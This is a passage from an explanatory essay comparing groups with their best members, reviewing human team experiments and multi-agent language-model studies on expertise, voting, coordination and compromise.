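The groups' solutions were higher in quality than those of a randomly chosen individual but lower than those of the highest-scoring one. The gap between the groups and the highest-scoring individual was small, at most about 0.16 of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant. It was much the same at every level of complexity, so the groups did not outperform the best individual even on harder problems.

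The groups' advantage on the hardest problem was in efficiency. For example, a group that scores 85% in five minutes (17 points a minute) is more efficient than a person who scores 88% in six minutes (about 14.7 points a minute), even though the group's solution is worse. *The Task Space*, a paper on classifying what teams do, describes the experiment as showing that groups outperform individuals only when the task is complex enough. This is a fair summary of the results for efficiency, but not for solution quality.

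This measure of efficiency also ignores how many people are working. A manager with three hard room problems and three people would get them all solved much sooner by giving one to each person than by having the three work together on each problem in turn. If there is only one problem and it is urgent, the group's speed may be worth the extra labour.

The experimenters recorded every move, so they could see how groups and individuals spent their time. Groups always produced their first solution sooner than individuals, and on the hardest problem they also reached their best solution sooner. But at every level of complexity, they then spent longer exploring alternatives and agreeing to stop. As problems got harder, the drawbacks of working together stayed about the same while the benefits grew, so groups became worthwhile only on harder problems. Division of labour may explain the benefits,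 but the experimenters couldn't rule out other causes, such as members taking turns to think and act.

Groups also tried more solutions, and a wider range of them, than the highest-scoring individuals did, but the best solutions they found were no better. They also failed to submit their best solution about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that the strongest solvers may have a better mental picture of the problem, so they can reject poor arrangements without trying them. If so, one person's better mental picture helped more than a wider search by three people, as a defender of the best-member limit would expect.

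If anything, the comparison favoured the groups. Someone who scored highest in the earlier phase won't always score highest again, so choosing the best of three people in hindsight would have set a higher standard. But the experiment doesn't show the most that groups or individuals could achieve, because people used only about six of the ten minutes allowed on the hardest problem. They also usually scored above 80%, so the results don't show what happens when every individual fails.

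Almaatouq and colleagues think groups may have a poor record in the laboratory because experimenters usually give them very simple tasks. They count Laughlin's code-breaking experiments, which used relatively complex tasks, among the clearest evidence of superior group performance.

Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in a small experiment, *Better together?* (2026). They gave room-assignment problems to 85 people, mostly students, who worked alone or in groups of three on a video call. The harder version had eight students to assign to six rooms under eight constraints.

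| | Average score alone | Average score in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 94% | 100% |
| Harder problems | 94% | 90% |

The difference was statistically significant on the easy problems but narrowly missed significance on the harder ones. Even this overstates the evidence, because each group condition had only seven groups (21 people), and the analysis counted every person separately although group members shared their answers.

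Some features of the experiment may have made group work harder. One member shared a screen for the group, which Nederhand and colleagues think may have led the others to contribute less. Participants couldn't take notes, so the groups couldn't use the written records that pairwise decomposition relies on. The experiment also didn't compare groups with the best individual, and Nederhand and colleagues recommend that future studies use nominal groups.

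A task can also be difficult because it requires specialist knowledge rather than because it has many connected parts. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) compared pairs with individuals on a citizen-science task, in which volunteers classify images for researchers. Both individuals and pairs were less accurate and less efficient on more specialised versions of the task. As the title indicates, a pair can lose more by coordinating than it gains from a second person.

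### Why some groups do better than others

People in this dispute also often cite experiments on what distinguishes good groups from bad ones. Sternberg and Williams found in 1988 that the highest IQ in a group predicts the quality of its work. This could be true even if every group did much better than its best member, so the finding is weaker evidence for the best-member limit than it seems.

To find out whether groups outperform their best members, we have to compare each group's score with its best member's score on the same task. Showing that the best member's ability predicts the group's score is not enough. Suppose the best members of three groups would score 50, 60 and 70 alone. Their ability would predict the group scores perfectly whether the groups scored 45, 55 and 65, each 5 points below its best member, or 65, 75 and 85, each 15 points above.

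The same problem affects a better-known finding on the other side. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern they describe as a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and her colleagues gave small groups a variety of tasks, including visual puzzles and moral judgements, and found that groups that did well on one tended to do well on the rest. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) describes this as a team-level factor and reports nearly 700 participants across the two studies.

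Woolley called the factor collective intelligence. It predicted a group's performance better than the average or highest intelligence of its members did. Groups tended to have higher collective intelligence when members shared the talking fairly equally and were good at reading emotions. Researchers measure skill at reading emotions by showing people 36 photographs of eyes and asking them to choose which of four words describes each expression.

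Other psychologists doubted that individual ability mattered so little. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported new experiments in which members' IQs explained most of the differences between groups. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several studies and found little support for a general factor. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined many studies in a larger analysis. They found the factor again and concluded that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

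In *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023) used the groups from their room experiment to compare several explanations at once. They measured members' average skill, how much it varied, how well members read emotions, and whether they approached the problems in different ways. For example, some people started by putting each student in the room that student valued most, while others started with the students who had conflicts.

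Average skill predicted performance better than all the other factors combined. Sensitivity to emotion and variety of skill also predicted it, but much less strongly. Groups that talked more took longer and gained little in quality. Groups that took turns more were considerably faster.

This is good evidence that skilled members matter for room-assignment problems. However, the researchers measured skill on the same kind of problem that the groups later solved, which gave it an advantage over more general traits as a predictor of group performance. Woolley's groups did a wider range of tasks, and how well people get on may matter more when they make a moral judgement together than when they assign 18 students to eight rooms.

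The general factor compares groups with one another, so the dispute over it doesn't bear directly on the best-member limit. In the example with three groups, the ranking was the same whether every group beat its best member or none did, and the same would be true if the groups took ten different tests. A group can therefore have high collective intelligence and still do worse than its best member would alone.

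### A divided system with loops

These experiments leave out the case that matters most for the lake. Michaelsen's students all saw the same questions. In the room experiments, everyone could see the whole problem and was told the constraints, so nobody had to discover how the parts affected one another. The room problems have many interacting constraints but no feedback loops, because the students assigned to rooms don't then change rooms in response to one another.

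Some experiments use tasks closer to analysing interacting systems. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested in the laboratory whether groups make monetary policy decisions more slowly than individuals, and found no significant difference in speed. *Collaborative Problem Solving in Mixed Reality* (2024) studies people analysing networks together. It describes groups as less effective than the pooled results of the same number of individuals, and says there is little evidence that harder tasks change this. The beer game divides a system with feedback among several players, but they couldn't talk, and nobody ran the whole supply chain alone.

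A direct test would use a simulated lake with perhaps ten parts and feedback loops that the experimenters have chosen. Each team member would study a few links, and the team would combine the results to forecast what happens when one part changes. Each member would also forecast changes alone in a different but equally difficult lake, with access to the records for every link. Half of the members would work alone before joining the team and half afterwards, so that practice didn't favour either condition.

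The experiment would need to control for working time. If five people spend two hours on a team forecast, each should have two hours alone in one version of the experiment and ten, the team's combined total, in another. A team that beats its best member only in the two-hour version may have won because of the extra labour. If it also wins when that member has ten hours, extra labour does not explain the result.

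The experimenters would also have to choose the best member fairly, because if each person makes only one forecast, the highest scorer may just be the luckiest. They could use several lakes to identify the best member, then compare that person with the team on other lakes. Some of the lakes should be ones that nobody working alone can forecast better than chance, since a team that reliably succeeded on those would be doing something none of its members had managed.

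Running the test with and without notes would also be useful. If the best member matches the team only when allowed notes, working memory probably limited that person, and notes can substitute for teammates. If the team still does better when everyone has notes and enough time, its members must be contributing something else, such as catching one another's mistakes.

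## Experiments with teams of AI agents

The simulated lake would be easier to test with AI agents than with people. An agent is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, that works in repeated steps such as searching the web or running code. A student who has taken a test alone remembers the questions when the group takes it, but experimenters can start a fresh copy of a model with no memory of earlier attempts. They can therefore test the best member alone on the same problem as the team, as often as they like. They can also set the number of agents, the messages they exchange and how much text each one receives, up to the model's context window, which is the most text it can take into account at once.

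### One expert among four

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents achieve strong synergy when nobody organises their work for them. Four agents answered alone, discussed the problem for four rounds, and then each gave a final answer. The most common final answer became the team's answer.

Two of the tasks were survival exercises, in which the team ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third task, the team ranked four candidates for student president, and the facts that everyone knew pointed to the wrong one. The agents ran on two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. In some teams the experimenters made one agent an expert by giving it all the special information, and in others they divided that information among the four agents.

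The table gives the average error with a single expert, counted as the total number of places by which items were out of position.

| Task | Expert alone | Team not told who the expert is | Team told | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The teams did badly when one agent knew much more than the rest. Telling the team who the expert was hardly helped on the survival tasks. Four experts together did about as well as one, so discussion does no obvious harm when everyone is well informed.

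When the experimenters divided the information among the four agents, they compared the team with a single agent that had all of it. That agent resembles a best member who knows everything its teammates know, though it wasn't on the team. The teams did worse than this agent on all three tasks. The gap was smallest on the student president task when team members knew who had which information.

Pappu and colleagues think the agents compromised too readily. In one discussion of the moon task, the expert said a heating unit should stay low on the list because spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point but suggested eighth place as a compromise. On the moon and student president tasks, teams that compromised more did worse, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. The yacht task showed the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance.

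These are correlations, but a further test supports the explanation. A program that searched for better instructions eventually produced ones that had the agents copy the expert exactly, and the teams' error on the moon task fell from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert's error when working alone was 13.6, so even these teams did worse than their best member.

Among teams of two, four and eight agents, the larger ones did worse relative to the expert. But compromise also protected teams from a bad member. When one agent had the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the result, the team's answer hardly suffered. Pappu and colleagues suspect that agents compromise because models are trained to be agreeable, but they did not test this.

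### What a shortfall of 41% means

The paper also reports that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1% on five tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each team had four different models, such as GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and answered 100 questions per test.

| Test | Best single model | Team not told | Team told | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
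| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The 41.1% comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On 47.5% of the questions, at least one model was right, while the team was right on 28%, which is about 41% less. This comparison uses the "truth wins" standard from the quiz that Ann, Ben and Cara took, under which the best member can change with every question. GPT-5, the best model over the whole test, scored 29%, only one percentage point more than the team.

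The teams that weren't told which member was the expert fell short of the best single model by two points or less on four tests and by 10.5 points on MATH-500. A two-point gap on 100 questions could easily be chance. These teams therefore showed no strong synergy, but usually scored close to their best member.

The teams that were told which member was the expert scored higher than the best single model on four of the five tests. This isn't good evidence for strong synergy either, because the experimenters used the answer key to choose the expert for each question, naming a model that had answered correctly whenever there was one. The paper's conclusion applies the 6.3% to 41.1% range to teams that knew the expert, but in its results their shortfall was about 4% to 24%.

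Discussion did help teams to recognise good answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a vote without discussion scored 14%, half the team's score with discussion. GPT-5 answered correctly about twice as often as any of its teammates, so they could easily outvote it when it was right, and discussion seems to have prevented this on many questions.

### Which tasks gain from a team

Pappu's teams discussed whole questions, whereas the lake managers want to divide a question into parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, team and task. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, talked to one another, or did both. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same limit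 on total steps.

| Task | Change in success rate, from the worst kind of team to the best |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Searching the web | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | −11% to +6% |
| Typing commands to run a computer | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

These are changes relative to one agent, averaged over eight or nine models. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded on 35% of tasks and a team with a coordinator on 63%. A single agent tended to search sources one at a time and cover too few, while team members could search different sources at the same time.

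This is probably the strongest result in favour of teams in these experiments, but much of the gain doesn't depend on teamwork. A nominal group, whose agents never communicated and whose results were pooled, already achieved a gain of 57%, completing about 55% of tasks. Communication and coordination therefore account only for the rise from 55% to 63%. Kim and colleagues also put the overhead of a coordinated team at 285% of a single agent's work, so extra labour may explain some of the gain even though the maximum number of steps was the same.

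In Minecraft, a single agent succeeded on 57% of tasks, and teams succeeded on 17% to 35%. To make a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to handle the recipe, another to manage the materials and a third to make the wall, although only the third job was necessary. The agents then used up their limited steps and text on messages.

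Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A lone agent was already above that level in Minecraft, so the teams there may have failed because the steps had to be done in order, because one agent was already good enough, or both. A low single-agent success rate doesn't guarantee a large gain. Single agents succeeded on only 32% of the web searches, and the best kind of team added three percentage points.

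*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) varied the structure of the work more directly. Each team, made up of one to five copies of a model, received 20 small programming jobs. In the most parallel version, 18 jobs were independent of one another. In a mixed version, 10 formed a chain, each depending on the one before. In the most serial version, 16 depended on one another.

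They compared the teams' speed with Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that share work. If a fraction $p$ of the work can go on at the same time, $s$ workers can be at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

times as fast as one. For five agents the limit is about 3.6 when $p$ is 0.9, but only 1.7 when $p$ is 0.5 and 1.2 when it is 0.2. As the law predicts, the parallel jobs gained most from extra agents and the serial ones gained almost nothing. On serial jobs, teams used nearly six times as much text as a single agent and were only 13% faster on average.

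Teams were typically 1.36 times as fast as one agent when the experimenters assigned the work in advance, but 0.88 times as fast when the members chose their own jobs. Members who chose their own jobs overwrote one another's files and started jobs before the work those jobs depended on was ready. Their teams typically failed 19 checks of their code along the way, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned jobs. However, the teams that chose their own jobs spent less time waiting for a slow member, because others could pick up that agent's work.

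Mieczkowski and colleagues measured speed, so their results don't show whether a team can solve a harder problem than one agent can. They also specified in advance which jobs depended on which, but the lake managers would have to discover this.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that looks more like an exception to the best-member limit. It used the disc puzzle from Shaw's 1932 experiment with twenty discs instead of three, so the shortest solution has $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In earlier work, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution did well with up to five or six discs and almost always failed with more.

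Meyerson's system gave each move to a fresh agent, which received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs. The agent returned the next move and the new position, which the system passed to the next agent. Several agents answered at each step, and the system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. The agents ran on a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the system completed all the moves without an error.

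Voting makes a huge difference over so many steps. If an agent is right with probability $p$, there is only one plausible wrong answer, and errors are independent, an answer that wins by $k$ votes is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

An agent that makes one mistake in a thousand moves has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row without voting. If a move must lead by two votes to be chosen, the chance of a perfect solution is about 35%, and if it must lead by three, the chance is 99.9%.

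The lake team could use the same method. Suppose each answer has a 99% chance of being right. If the managers ask for independent answers about each pair until one answer leads by two votes, the chance that all 190 findings are right rises from 15% to 98%. This takes slightly more than two answers per pair on average.

Meyerson and colleagues call their result a "multi-agent advantage", a solution that no single agent could have produced. But every agent was a copy of the same model and passed on a written record of the position, which is very close to one person working with a notebook. The system succeeded where a single long attempt would fail because each copy had little to read and other copies checked its answer. The result therefore shows how much written records and repeated checking can add to what one model can do.

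People also divided the problem, assigning each agent one move, and gave every agent a strategy that works for any even number of discs. (Models often suggest this strategy themselves.) Meyerson and colleagues did this to test whether agents could carry out a plan, not whether they could devise one.

The moves also form a chain without feedback, since each position determines the next move and nothing later changes which earlier move was right. In the lake, algae, clarity and weeds form a loop, so the person studying algae can't hand over a final result. AI agents have faced feedback loops in the beer game, but each agent ran one business in the supply chain, and the team didn't analyse the chain as a whole.

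### Ideas from one agent or several

Results differ for problems without a right answer. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected ideas for six tasks, such as reducing plastic waste or coping with a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Five people rated each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from. The creativity score was the product of the two ratings.

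| Model | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.253 | 0.298 |
| o3, low reasoning effort | 0.289 | 0.345 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 0.306 | 0.345 |

The best kind of team beat a single copy of the same model in all three cases, by 0.39 to 0.61 standard deviations. This is a form of strong synergy, but choosing the best of several kinds of team after seeing the scores exaggerates their advantage. How the agents talked also mattered. GPT-4.1 teams that didn't discuss their ideas scored 0.212, less than one agent alone. Teams of six did no better than teams of three.

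The gap between AI and human teams was much larger, at 1.5 standard deviations. AI teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151. But a single agent scored at least 0.253, so most of the gap comes from the models rather than teamwork. Hu and colleagues didn't compare the human teams with their best members, so we can't tell from these results whether those teams achieved strong synergy.

### Newer models still give way

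The models in most of these experiments are now old. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. It counted only tasks that a model could solve alone when given all the facts, so its results can show that a model does worse in a team than alone, but not that a team can solve a task none of its members could solve alone.

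In some tasks, a model and a teammate had to find the division of goods that was worth the most to them combined. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic always found the best division when working alone. They found it 84% of the time with an ordinary teammate, and 14% of the time with a teammate that followed a script of pressure, guilt and threats to leave. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best division of camping supplies, worth 39 points, but then accepted one worth 37 when its teammate threatened to leave.

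So the tendency to compromise that Pappu's teams showed hasn't disappeared as models have improved. More reasoning didn't help either. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to the pushy teammate in 90% of runs at its usual setting and 96% at high effort. But giving in often did little harm, because the deals that the leading models made under pressure were worth 95% of the best possible total on average.

The new models did better at getting information out of teammates, a skill that integration depends on. In another set of tasks, a teammate held the deciding fact but didn't realise it was important. The leading models passed 88% of these tests, mostly by asking until they had what they needed, while open-weight models passed 30%. The lake team could face the same problem if the person who studied oxygen didn't know that the trout forecast depended on her table.

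### Why people may do better or worse

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If errors in the disc puzzle had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong much more often before Meyerson and colleagues threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted. Even afterwards, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

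Voting makes a mistake more likely when most copies of a model share it. If a model has a 40% chance of getting a step right, and most copies make the same error, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance to 23%. A person with different training might notice the error, so members of a human team could gain more from checking one another's work than copies of a model do.

A context window also holds far more than human working memory. All 760 entries in the lake's tables would fill only a few thousand words, which a current model can read at once, while a person can relate about four variables. A model may still reason badly about what it has read, and Meyerson and colleagues note that answers become less reliable as the text gets longer. But a single agent can keep all its earlier work in its context window, whereas agents in a team have to summarise their work for one another and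 may leave out something important. A person working alone forgets most of the details anyway, so dividing a large system may help people even where it makes AI agents perform worse.
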